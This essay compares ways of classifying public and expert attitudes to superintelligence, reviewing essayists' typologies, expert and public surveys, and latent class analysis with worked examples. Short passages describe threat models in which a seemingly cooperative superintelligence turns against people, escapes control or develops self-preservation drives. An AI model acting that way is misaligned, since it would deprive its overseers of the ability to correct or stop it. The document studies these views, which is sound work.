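# Companion, Threat and Indifference: How Public Attitudes to Superintelligence Are Sorted, and What Each Overlooks

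## What the three views are, and how attitudes are sorted into types

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking, from scientific research to persuasion. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it. People respond to the prospect in broadly three ways. Some expect to live alongside such systems, some expect to be endangered by them, and some give the matter little thought. This division is a synthesis, because essayists and survey researchers have grouped opinion on AI many times, often into three, but with different labels and with groups that only partly match these views.

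Suppose an interviewer asks three people what they expect to happen if a company builds an AI far more capable than any human. A nurse says people will get used to it. She imagines a tireless colleague, perhaps eventually a friend, and wonders whether people will owe it decent treatment in return. An electrician says nobody could control it for long, and that people would suffer whether or not it meant them harm. A shopkeeper has heard of superintelligence but has rent to worry about, and he picks the middle option.

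The nurse holds the companion view, the expectation that people and advanced AI can live together as partners, friends or fellow beings. The electrician holds the threat view, the expectation that advanced AI will endanger people. The threat view includes many people besides the "doomers" of press coverage. Yglesias (2024) observed in *What the AI debate is really about* that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls a supporter of utilities regulation an "electricity doomer".

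The shopkeeper holds the indifference view, which is a lack of concern about advanced AI. People hold it for different reasons. Some have never paid attention, some do not believe the technology will work, some are resigned because they see nothing they could do, and some have weighed the arguments and judge the risk to be small. A survey that records only low worry cannot distinguish between these groups. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* raised this difficulty about a 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Respondents in middle-income countries were less apprehensive about AI than those in high-income countries, but they had also heard less about it, so their lower concern may reflect unfamiliarity more than judgement.

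The views can also overlap, because the companion and threat views are expectations about what AI will do, whereas the indifference view describes a person's state of mind. Someone who expects disaster and is resigned to it fits both the threat and indifference definitions. How a researcher classifies him depends on which of his answers the researcher counts.

### Belief, feeling, preference and salience

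An "attitude" to superintelligence can mean any of four things. A belief, here, is a judgement of how probable an outcome is. A feeling is an emotion such as fear, hope or anger. A policy preference is what a person wants governments or companies to do. Salience is how much a person thinks about the issue, as distinct from what she says when asked about it.

A fourth respondent, a librarian, tells the interviewer that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and she puts the chance at one in ten. This doesn't really frighten her, but she thinks governments should ban superintelligence because she sees no reason to take a chance of that size. She cannot remember thinking about any of this before the interview. Her answers are consistent and sincere, yet how a pollster classified her would depend on the question. A pollster who asked only about risk would count her among the worried, and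 one who asked about emotions would count her among the unconcerned. One who asked people to name the most important problem facing the country would not hear her mention superintelligence.

Most of the available evidence covers only the belief part of attitudes. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about AI from what they feel and how they act, and warn that none of these translates directly into another. They examined 189 studies of public opinion from 2014 to 2023 and found that 88% of the survey questions were about knowledge and beliefs, 7% about behaviour and 4% about emotions. Many more polls have been run since 2023, so the proportions may have shifted. But types built from those questions will mostly be types of belief, even if their labels suggest otherwise.

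Belief alone has several parts that can be measured separately. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts rated the same statements, including that AI "destroys humanity", separately for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. A respondent could therefore rate an outcome as both terrible and very unlikely, which a single question about "concern" would not allow.

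Journalists often confuse one of the four with another. In September 2026 the news outlet Politico published a poll in which a majority of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) presented that judgement of risk as an emotion in the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The librarian would have been part of that majority, but she is not terrified. Belief and preference also differed in the same poll. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause in AI development, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but did not favour a pause.

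People close to the subject can also hold a belief without showing the matching emotion. The forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* calls this the "logic/emotion gap". It observes that people who fear for their jobs sound sad or angry, whereas talk of extinction seldom carries comparable emotion, and it attributes much of this to the vagueness of the concept. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) describes an interview in which Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at the AI company Anthropic, calmly explained that nearly every human being would become permanently unemployable. Teslo says Lin's detachment could be read as indifference, but thinks it may equally come from working in a small circle of like-minded people. Since either reading is possible, a person's type cannot be reliably inferred from tone.

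Policy preferences are no better a guide to the underlying view. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The electrician would sign it, and so might the nurse, who wants a good companion and may be willing to wait for one.

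Salience is the least studied of the four. The clearest evidence comes from campaigners' research on what moves people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. The paper proposes campaigning on such everyday concerns to raise AI's political salience. Because the test measured responses to prompts, it cannot show how often people think about superintelligence unprompted, but it does suggest that many people who would agree that the danger exists are not moved by it.

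### Types that authors propose and types that researchers derive

A typology sorts people or opinions into a few types. An author can propose the types after following a debate, or a researcher can derive them statistically from survey answers.

The many proposed typologies do not all sort the same thing. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) sorts the people who speak in the public debate, and calls those who see AI as a danger to human existence "Doomsayers". On his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly sorts the relationships people might have with AIs. In one the AI is a slave and in another it is an overlord, though he thinks the overlord highly unlikely. The blog Wait But Why (2015) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in sorting outcomes into two broad categories, one of which is extinction. A scheme that works for speakers, relationships or outcomes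 may not work for sorting the public; the nurse, for example, could discuss all of Kelly's relationships without fitting any of them.

Among types derived from survey answers, the closest match to the three views comes from a Swedish study. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 adults and used latent class analysis, a statistical method that infers unobserved groups from patterns in people's answers. They found optimists (46.7%), ambivalents (42.2%) and a small class with a "skeptical or indifferent" attitude (11.2%). These groups match the three views only loosely, because they are based on five yes-or-no beliefs about what AI will lead to, such as medical breakthroughs or mass unemployment. The optimists expect good results from AI, but they don't necessarily expect it to be a companion. The survey answers also don't show whether people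 who doubt that AI will change much are bothered by the subject.

Both kinds of typology need the same four qualities to be of use, though they tend to fail in different places.

The first is clear boundaries. An essayist's types need a rule that would lead two readers to put the same person in the same group, and essays rarely give one. A statistical procedure does, but the people may be less distinct than the groups. The Swedish ambivalents, for example, combine the hopes of one camp with the fears of another. Their estimated probability of expecting major medical advances was 81%, and that of expecting superintelligent machines beyond human control was 65%. The number of groups is also partly a matter of judgement. One standard measure of statistical fit favoured three classes and another favoured four, and the researchers chose three partly because three were easier to interpret.

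A typology should also cover most people, but typologies of a public debate tend to describe those who take part in it and leave out people who don't. In *The UK AI Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, Stone (2026) objects that public opinion is still discussed in crude terms, as "Excited or afraid", for or against. In surveys, the size of each group also depends on the answers offered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and noted that many people choose a middle answer when they can; 37% did so in a recent Pew survey. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% saw the two as equal. People who choose a middle answer may be torn, may have weighed the matter and found it balanced,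 or may just want to finish the questionnaire. Counting all of them as indifferent would greatly overstate how common indifference is.

Stability over time is harder to check. If a person is a companion type in March and a threat type in June, the type describes a passing mood. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that tracked American attitudes to AI over time, and they said there were remarkably few such surveys anywhere. Pew has since built up a US series, with four rounds since 2022 according to Hindustan Times. Repeated polls like these show whether a group is growing, but researchers would have to survey the same people again to learn whether individuals stay in it.

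The last quality is predictive validity, which is how well a person's type forecasts something that was not used to define the type. If a researcher defines the threat group by its belief that AI is dangerous, finding that this group worries more about AI does not show predictive validity. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) make this point in *Conditional Values*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, about an earlier study that had found enthusiasts, sceptics and indecisive respondents. Those groups were bound to differ on AI because questions about AI had defined them. Flanders and Nungsari instead used only broader values and social position to sort 40,960 people in 24 country samples into eleven profiles, then looked at how each profile judged AI. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2%, and most of the variation was between people with the same profile. General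 values therefore do not sort people neatly into supporters and opponents of AI.

### Uncaring AI, fear and hostility

"Indifference" can also mean a machine's lack of concern for people, which is nearly the opposite of the shopkeeper's lack of concern about AI. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) uses the word this way when it concludes that the risks of AI "arise from indifference, not malevolence". It argues that a very capable system pursuing some goal could harm people without malice because their interests play no part in that goal, much as humans have disregarded the welfare of less intelligent species. Calling such a system "uncaring AI" avoids confusing the two meanings. The electrician may well fear uncaring AI, and the shopkeeper's lack of concern has no bearing on whether it is possible.

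People can also fear AI without being hostile towards it, or the reverse. An illustrator, for example, may detest image generators while thinking the idea of superintelligence absurd. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes negative American opinion as "ranging from hate to fear", and treats opposition to data centres as separate from worry about extinction. Hostility can also be directed at the people who develop AI. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," Lin said in the interview that Teslo discusses. A poll that finds widespread dislike of AI therefore does not show that the threat view is widespread, because that view requires an expectation of danger.

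### What counts as a weakness in a view

It is fairer to judge each view by whether it leaves out considerations its own holders would accept as relevant than to judge it by the standards of another view. The electrician thinks the nurse is naive, she thinks he is paranoid, and both think the shopkeeper isn't paying attention, but these criticisms mostly restate a disagreement about probability.

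The nurse hopes for a real partnership, so she would agree that it matters whether a friendly manner is good evidence of what a system will do when it has power. If she has never asked, that is a gap by her own standards. The electrician wants fewer people to come to harm, and would have to grant that a long delay could lead to more deaths if AI would otherwise have produced new medicines. The shopkeeper is a harder case because he hasn't thought about the subject, so he has no argument to find fault with. But he does care about some things, including his shop, and a consideration that affects them is relevant to him on his own terms. Someone who is just as unconcerned after working through the arguments on both sides may have no such weakness, even if she later turns out to be wrong.

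The standard applies whether the risk from superintelligence is high or low. Even if every future system proved harmless, the nurse would still have failed to ask a question she should have asked. The same is true of the electrician, who overlooked the downsides of delay and would still have a gap in his thinking if his fears proved correct.

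## How essayists and experts classify views of superintelligence

Authors who classify opinions about superintelligence usually start from one or two questions, such as whether anyone could control it or whether humanity should build it. The choice of question limits which views they can find. An author who asks whether to build superintelligence will find supporters and opponents, but will have no category for people without an opinion.

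### Whether anyone could control it

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts' public statements into three "doctrines" according to how far the experts expect AI to transform the world and whether they think people will be able to control it. The paper focuses mainly on the consequences for national and global security.

People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. They argue that once AI systems can do most AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, and even a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leader could then use its AI to design weapons, or defences against nuclear weapons, that no rival could match. Amadori and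 colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, as a clear example of someone who holds this view.

Those who hold the extinction doctrine also expect AI to progress rapidly and become enormously powerful, but they think people will lose control of superintelligence. This could happen suddenly, if a system that had seemed cooperative turned against people, or gradually, if competing companies and armies handed more and more decisions to AI. Most goals such a system might have would require energy and computing infrastructure, so it would eventually take resources that people need to live. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pioneered the study of these risks, puts the probability of extinction above 95%. The two doctrines disagree mainly about whether researchers will find a reliable way to control superintelligence before someone builds it.

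People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human work without causing a catastrophe or overturning the existing system of states and markets. Some regard AI as a normal technology comparable to electricity, while others expect nearly universal unemployment. The group includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of extinction at zero, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to create new kinds of work but has speculated that venture capital might be the last human occupation. Its members are grouped mostly by what they do not expect, so the category includes everyone who fits neither of the other two.

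The four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI safety company, and their sympathies affect their wording. In their conclusion, they call people who see AI as an ordinary technological race "heedless or even dismissive of superintelligence ambitions", but they don't criticize people who fear extinction in similar terms. LeCun would presumably reply that he has considered those ambitions and found them unrealistic.

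Amadori and colleagues also acknowledge that the doctrines classify statements better than people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appears under all three. They cite him on the need for democracies to stay ahead in AI, list his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe (which includes deliberate misuse), and treat one of his essays as embodying the replacement doctrine.

A much longer list comes from a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The member spent about four hours writing down thirteen stances on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do, from roughly ten years of conversations and online posts. Some are predictions, such as that AGI will very likely kill everyone, or that it has almost no chance of arriving for decades. Others are strategies,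 such as that Western countries should build AGI before China does. One is that AGI is an incoherent concept because intelligence is not a single quantity. The compiler concluded that people disagree along several dimensions, not only over whether AGI is dangerous.

### Whether humanity should build it

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1989) warned that twenty-first-century politics would probably center on which species should dominate the planet, and called for a world conference on the question. He had named the two sides Cosmists and Terrans by August 1997, when Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) discussed a magazine interview with him. Some years later, de Garis set out the full scheme in *The Artilect War*.

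Hugo de Garis uses "artilect" to mean an artificial intellect far beyond the human one. He estimates that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, from 10¹¹ neurons that each have about 10⁴ connections signalling up to 10 times a second. A hand-held machine that stored one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, 10²⁴ times as many. These figures measure only raw speed, and he accepts that engineers would still need discoveries from neuroscience to turn it into intelligence.

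Cosmists want to build artilects. They see this as the next step in evolution and treat it almost as a religion, and they think human curiosity and military rivalry make it inevitable. Terrans oppose building artilects because a vastly superior being might come to see people as pests. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. De Garis expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions, because Terrans would have to strike before artilects became too powerful to defeat, and Cosmists would see the attack coming.

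He wants to warn people and interest philosophers, but he is not a Terran himself. He was directing a project to build an artificial brain when he wrote the paper, and he describes himself as highly ambivalent. That may be why he gives Cosmists and Terrans six arguments each. Even so, he assumes that Terrans would be willing to kill millions of people, and the electrician would hardly accept that description of himself.

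De Garis has no group for people who don't care. He thought the debate was still largely confined to technical specialists and everyone else would join it as household robots became smarter every year.

The physicist Max Tegmark added a question about timing in his book *Life 3.0*. The title refers to technological life that could redesign its own body and mind. Digital utopians consider artificial life a natural and desirable next step in evolution, according to Life Club's *Life 3.0 Summary and Review*. SuperSummary's *Life 3.0* gives the example of Google co-founder Larry Page, whose utopianism Elon Musk resisted in an argument Tegmark recounts. Techno-skeptics doubt that artificial life will have much impact. The beneficial-AI movement takes the prospect seriously and wants to steer it towards a good outcome.

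Readingraphics' *Book Summary* notes that Tegmark puts himself in the beneficial-AI movement. This category describes a combination of beliefs that a division into optimists and pessimists would hide. VICE's *the divide between people who hate and love artificial intelligence* pointed out when the book was new that the people who worry most about AI also believe that a friendly superintelligence could be enormously good for the world. The movement's name alone does not set it apart, since nobody could object to it and Page presumably thinks that AI will be beneficial too.

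### How people would relate to it

Kevin Kelly's classification leaves the most room for the companion view, because he starts from relationships between people and AIs. The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves* describes five modes. Kelly expects most AIs to be like pets or working animals, brilliant at one job and hopeless at others. He expects more advanced AIs to be like aliens, and to make good collaborators because they think differently from people. Spirits are slow, diffuse intelligences that inhabit and protect something like a power grid. Slaves do the unpleasant work, and Kelly wants to keep this mode to a minimum because he thinks people who mistreat AIs will also mistreat people. He considers the fifth mode, the overlord, highly unlikely.

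Kelly expects the same person to use several modes, since people will deal with thousands of kinds of AI. He also rules out some of what the nurse hopes for, predicting that AIs will not become friends, co-workers or lovers because people are hard to fool and find an almost-human machine unsettling. That prediction looks doubtful so far. Amadori and colleagues note that "AI companion" products are already commercially successful and that some people use them compulsively.

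Kelly's confidence about living with AI rests partly on his claim that intelligence has many dimensions, and that any real design gains on some of them by giving up others. In an essay against the idea of superhuman AI, Kelly (2017) used this claim to answer the question his audiences asked most often, which was whether AI would become so much smarter than people that humans would go extinct. If he is wrong, his first four modes offer little guidance on living with something far more capable than people.

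### How people dismiss the danger

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell sets out to rebut the replies that AI researchers and others give to warnings about superintelligence. He divides the replies into denial that there is a problem and deflection, where the speaker changes the subject.

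Some skeptics deny that superintelligence is possible. Russell's main example is Kelly, who argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing if intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet they survive only because people allow it. This is also a good reply to Kelly's point about trade-offs, since humans became dominant without being better at everything. Other skeptics say superintelligence is too far off to worry about. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution.

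Deflection often means pointing to AI's benefits. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell thinks this is backwards, because there will be no benefits unless people deal with the risks. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes another deflection in Russell's book, the claim that nobody can control research anyway. Russell answers that scientists already have ethical agreements on gene editing.

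Russell also speculates about motives. When a report by AI researchers claimed that superhuman machines were probably impossible, he suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field from attack. Some of his opponents had also questioned the motives of people who shared his worries, calling them Luddites. Motives are not evidence of whether a claim is true, but Russell also gives separate reasons for rejecting the report's claim.

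His account is an incomplete guide to the indifference view because it covers people who have argued in public and omits those who are inattentive or resigned. He also wrote in the book that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that poorly designed superintelligence would be a serious risk. This leaves no category for someone who has weighed the arguments and judges the risk to be small.

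### What a survey of experts found

These typologies rely on what prominent people have said or on what an author expects people to say. Field (2025) surveyed less prominent experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

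Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field derived from objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. They also rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts, four of them from AI safety. The survey defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a definition close to that of superintelligence.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the "controllable tool" cluster believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster believe that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

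The clusters are looser than these descriptions suggest. Field identified them from correlations between answers, whereas the Swedish researchers estimated which group each respondent belonged to. Field counted any correlation of 0.25 or more as a link, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents also gave answers from both clusters. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

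A majority of the experts (57%) agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare people should care about. Field says this belief had little correlation with the others, but its correlation with the expectation of self-preservation drives was 0.33, among the higher figures reported. Experts who expected AIs to have these drives were therefore somewhat more likely to think people might owe AIs consideration, a result that does not fit the division between companion and threat.

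Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely than the rest to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (15% versus 41%).

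Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The cause could also run the other way, since people who find the arguments weak have less reason to learn the terms. The sample included a few safety researchers, who know the terms and chose the field partly because they worry, and they will have strengthened the correlation between knowing the terms and worrying. Respondents also read a short, randomly assigned passage, which for most of them was a warning about technological risk, and their opinions barely changed. This result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause, though reading a short passage is not the same as knowing the research. Field is not neutral on the question and writes that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic", though the same paragraph also warns against undue alarm.

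The study appeared in January 2025, when 42% of respondents thought AGI was too far away to worry about. That share in particular may have changed since.

### Placing the types under the three views

The table shows the best match for each type. A type goes in the last column if it matches none of the three views or combines several.

| Scheme | Companion | Threat | Indifference | None, or more than one |
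|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly in The Technium | Pets, aliens, spirits | Overlord | | Slaves |
| Amadori and colleagues | | Extinction | | Dominance; replacement |
| Thirteen stances on AGI | | Severe risk with decent odds of survival; near-certain death | Too big to influence; safe because God wants it; a meaningless concept; no chance for decades | Wonderful, so build it fast; the West must be first; needed for economic growth; keep AI companies small; keep development open; discrimination matters more; deadly but morally superior to people |
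| de Garis | | Terrans | | Cosmists, Cyborgs |
| Tegmark's camps | | | Techno-skeptics | Digital utopians, beneficial-AI movement |
| Russell | | | Denial, deflection | |
| Field | | Uncontrollable agent | Controllable tool | |

Only Kelly's types fall under the companion view. The other authors mostly argued about whether AI is dangerous or whether to build it, and someone can answer both questions without considering whether people and AIs could be partners. A separate literature argues for coexistence.

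The threat view does well, but it includes anyone who expects danger, even people who don't mind it. Cosmists would build artilects despite the risk of extermination, because they believe humanity is destined to be a stepping stone to something higher. One of the thirteen stances goes further and holds that AGI will kill people but that this is no cause for worry, since whatever replaces them will matter more morally. (The replacement doctrine is a different idea, about jobs.) Someone with this belief expects the same outcome as the electrician but doesn't think it is bad.

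People who want to win a race to superintelligence are hard to place for another reason. Like the electrician, they think it could be extremely dangerous, but they emphasise the danger of a rival controlling it. A survey question about how dangerous AI is would group them with the electrician, even though he wants everyone to slow down and they want their own side to speed up.

A further position is that even a benevolent superintelligence would be disastrous. *Friendly AI will still be our master* argues this because people would live as the superintelligence's pets. The paper draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that freedom requires a kind of equality that pets do not have with their owners. Kelly also compared life with AI to keeping pets, but with people as the owners. Someone persuaded by the paper's argument might expect to live safely alongside a benevolent superintelligence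 and still want nobody to build it.

### What such schemes can show

A typology made by argument is most useful for setting out the possible positions and showing exactly where they differ. Amadori and colleagues do this well for the dominance and extinction doctrines, which share nearly every premise except the one about control. A clear typology can also reveal a position it leaves out. The two questions Amadori and colleagues ask allow for a superintelligence that escapes human control and treats people well anyway, which is roughly what the nurse hopes for, but none of the three doctrines covers it.

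People who disagree about superintelligence in theory can still agree about what to do. Russell ended his chapter on the debate by quoting a joke from the blog Slate Star Codex, in which sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to start work on the problem, without panicking or banning AI research. The joke has fitted the debate less well since October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

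None of these schemes can show how many people hold each view. De Garis asked his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects, and the votes usually fell between 60–40 in favour and 60–40 against. But his listeners had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and they could answer only yes or no. The compiler of the thirteen stances guessed that most of the world saw almost no chance of transformative AI for decades, but offered no data. Field collected data, but about 90% of the people contacted never replied, and experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

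## Surveys that divide the public into groups

Surveys of the general public, unlike essays, can estimate how many people hold each view. Researchers ask a large sample the same questions, then use a statistical method to look for groups who answered alike. Several teams have studied attitudes to AI this way since 2020 and found quite different groups, partly because they asked different questions and partly because the methods leave important decisions to the researcher.

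### How latent class analysis works

Latent class analysis assumes that a population consists of a few groups, called classes, which nobody can observe directly. Each class has a share, which is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. Each class also has answer probabilities, the chances that a member will give each possible answer to each question. If 80% of the companion class would agree that "AI would treat us well", the class's probability of agreeing with that statement is 0.8.

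The method also assumes local independence, which means that once the researcher knows a person's class, her answer to one question provides no further information about her answer to another. In the whole population, people who expect AI to treat them well probably worry less about it. Under this assumption, that link comes entirely from the mixture of classes, so within the companion class, people who expect good treatment would worry as often as those who don't.

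This assumption allows the researcher to multiply probabilities. The chance that a randomly chosen person belongs to class k and gives a particular set of answers is the share of that class, πₖ, times the probability of each answer within it. Adding up the classes gives the overall chance of those answers:

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × P(answer 1 | class k) × P(answer 2 | class k) × …

Multiplying this quantity across all respondents gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole set of survey responses. A computer searches for the shares and answer probabilities that make the likelihood as high as possible. It starts from random guesses and calculates the probability that each respondent belongs to each class. It uses those results to improve the guesses and repeats both steps until the likelihood stops rising. The search can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best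 overall, so researchers run it from many starting points.

The result is a list of numbered classes, each with its share of respondents and the probability that its members give each answer. The researcher still has to decide how many classes to keep and what to call them.

### A worked example

Suppose a survey has two yes-or-no questions and the researcher already knows the following (invented) numbers.

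| | Companion | Threat | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of agreeing that "AI would treat us well" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of worrying about AI every week | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

One respondent agrees that AI would treat us well and says she does not worry every week. For each class, the researcher multiplies the share by the chance of a yes to the first question and the chance of a no to the second:

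- Companion: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192
- Threat: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015
- Indifferent: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.057

These add up to 0.264, so about 26% of the population would answer as she did. Dividing each figure by 0.264 gives a 73% chance that she belongs to the companion class, 6% for threat and 22% for indifferent. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

A researcher might classify her as a companion type because that is her most probable class. The next table shows the result of classifying 1,000 people this way.

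| Treats us well? | Worries weekly? | Companion | Threat | Indifferent | Total | Filed as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48 | 35 | 3 | 86 | Companion |
| Yes | No | 192 | 15 | 57 | 264 | Companion |
| No | Yes | 12 | 315 | 7 | 334 | Threat |
| No | No | 48 | 135 | 133 | 316 | Threat |

The researcher classifies 350 of the 1,000 people as companion types, 650 as threat types and nobody as indifferent, although 200 are indifferent. Most of those 200 answered no to both questions, but slightly more threat types, who outnumber the indifferent, gave the same answers. In total, the researcher misclassifies 310 people.

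Assigning people to groups also makes the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 80% of the threat class, 40% of the companion class and 10% of the indifferent class want to ban superintelligence. The true gap between threat and companion is 40 percentage points. Among the people assigned to those two classes, support is 61% and 41%, so the gap appears to be only about 20 points. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the classes hardly predict policy preferences.

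Fors Connolly and colleagues, the Swedish researchers who found optimists, ambivalents and skeptics, assigned each person to the most likely class before comparing the classes by education and knowledge. Assigning people to the wrong class can blur the differences between classes, so the real differences may be larger than the researchers reported. Researchers can correct for this by using each person's class probabilities in later calculations, or by estimating how often people are assigned to the wrong class and adjusting the results.

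Real surveys need more than two questions. The example has eight unknown numbers: two shares (the third follows from them) and six answer probabilities. Its two questions have four possible combinations of answers, which give only three independent percentages. The Swedish survey's five yes-or-no questions had 32 possible combinations, enough to estimate the 17 numbers in its three-class model.

### Choosing the number of classes

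Adding a class almost always improves the fit, because a more flexible model can match the data more closely. Researchers therefore use measures that penalise complexity. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × ln(likelihood) + p × ln(n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, p is the number of shares and answer probabilities that the model estimates, and n is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better. By this measure, an extra class is worth adding if the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty.

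A second measure, entropy, shows how clearly the classes separate people. It equals 1 if every respondent certainly belongs to one class and 0 if every class is equally probable for everyone. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. The invented example scores about 0.39, which is why assigning each respondent to a single class works so poorly there. Many researchers also reject a solution if its smallest class contains less than 5% of the sample, since a class that small may be a quirk of the data.

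These measures can lead to different answers. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed nine questions that Pew asked American adults in August 2024. As civil engineers, they wanted to know whether people who worry about AI also worry about dangerous driving. They dropped anyone who had skipped any of the nine questions, which left 5,255 respondents, and tried every number of classes from one to seven.

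The BIC fell with each added class. Each one required estimating 31 more parameters, which added a penalty of about 266 points, but the improvement in fit was always larger. Even the seventh class lowered the BIC by about 100 points. The analysis stopped at seven classes, so it is unknown how many classes would give the lowest BIC.

The researchers chose four classes, partly because adding a fifth reduced the BIC by much less than adding the fourth had (687 points compared with 1,128, a drop of 39%). The same reasoning could also support stopping at three or six classes, since the reduction shrank by 69% between the third class and the fourth, and by 82% between the sixth and the seventh.

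The other measures narrowed the choice somewhat. The five-class solution included a class with only 1.5% of the sample, and the six-class solution had an entropy of 0.798, just below the usual minimum. But three classes separated people about as clearly as four, with an entropy of 0.817 compared with 0.819. Four was a reasonable number, but a headline such as "Americans fall into four groups on AI" would hide the fact that it was a choice.

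### Choosing the names

Rafe and colleagues divided respondents into four classes: Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). The last name is misleading, since "relaxed" or "mildly enthusiastic" would describe that class better. About 44% of its members were more excited than concerned about AI, and 38% trusted AI with important decisions, both the highest figures for any class. For each of the six specific risks, about half said they were "not too" or "not at all" concerned.

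The researchers defend the name because the class's answers varied widely, which they take as a sign of genuine uncertainty. But answers can also vary widely when every member has a settled opinion and the members disagree with each other. A class made up half of enthusiasts and half of people who have barely heard of AI would show the same pattern, even if none of them were torn.

"Ambivalent" meant something quite different in an earlier American study. Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, applied latent class analysis to a representative survey of 2,700 adults, asking about both the risks and the benefits of AI. Their data came from 2020, before chatbots were widely used. They found five segments, whose sizes Rafe and colleagues report:

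- the negative (33.3%), who thought the risks outweighed the benefits
- the ambivalent (28.5%), who saw high risks and high benefits
- the tepid (24.0%), who saw slightly more benefits than risks
- the ambiguous (7.5%), who saw moderate risks and benefits
- the indifferent (6.6%), who saw low risks and low benefits.

This is the ordinary meaning of ambivalence, and it also fits the Swedish ambivalents. The 28.5% of Americans classed as ambivalent about AI in 2020 and the 10.6% in 2024 are nearly opposite kinds of people, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that ambivalence fell.

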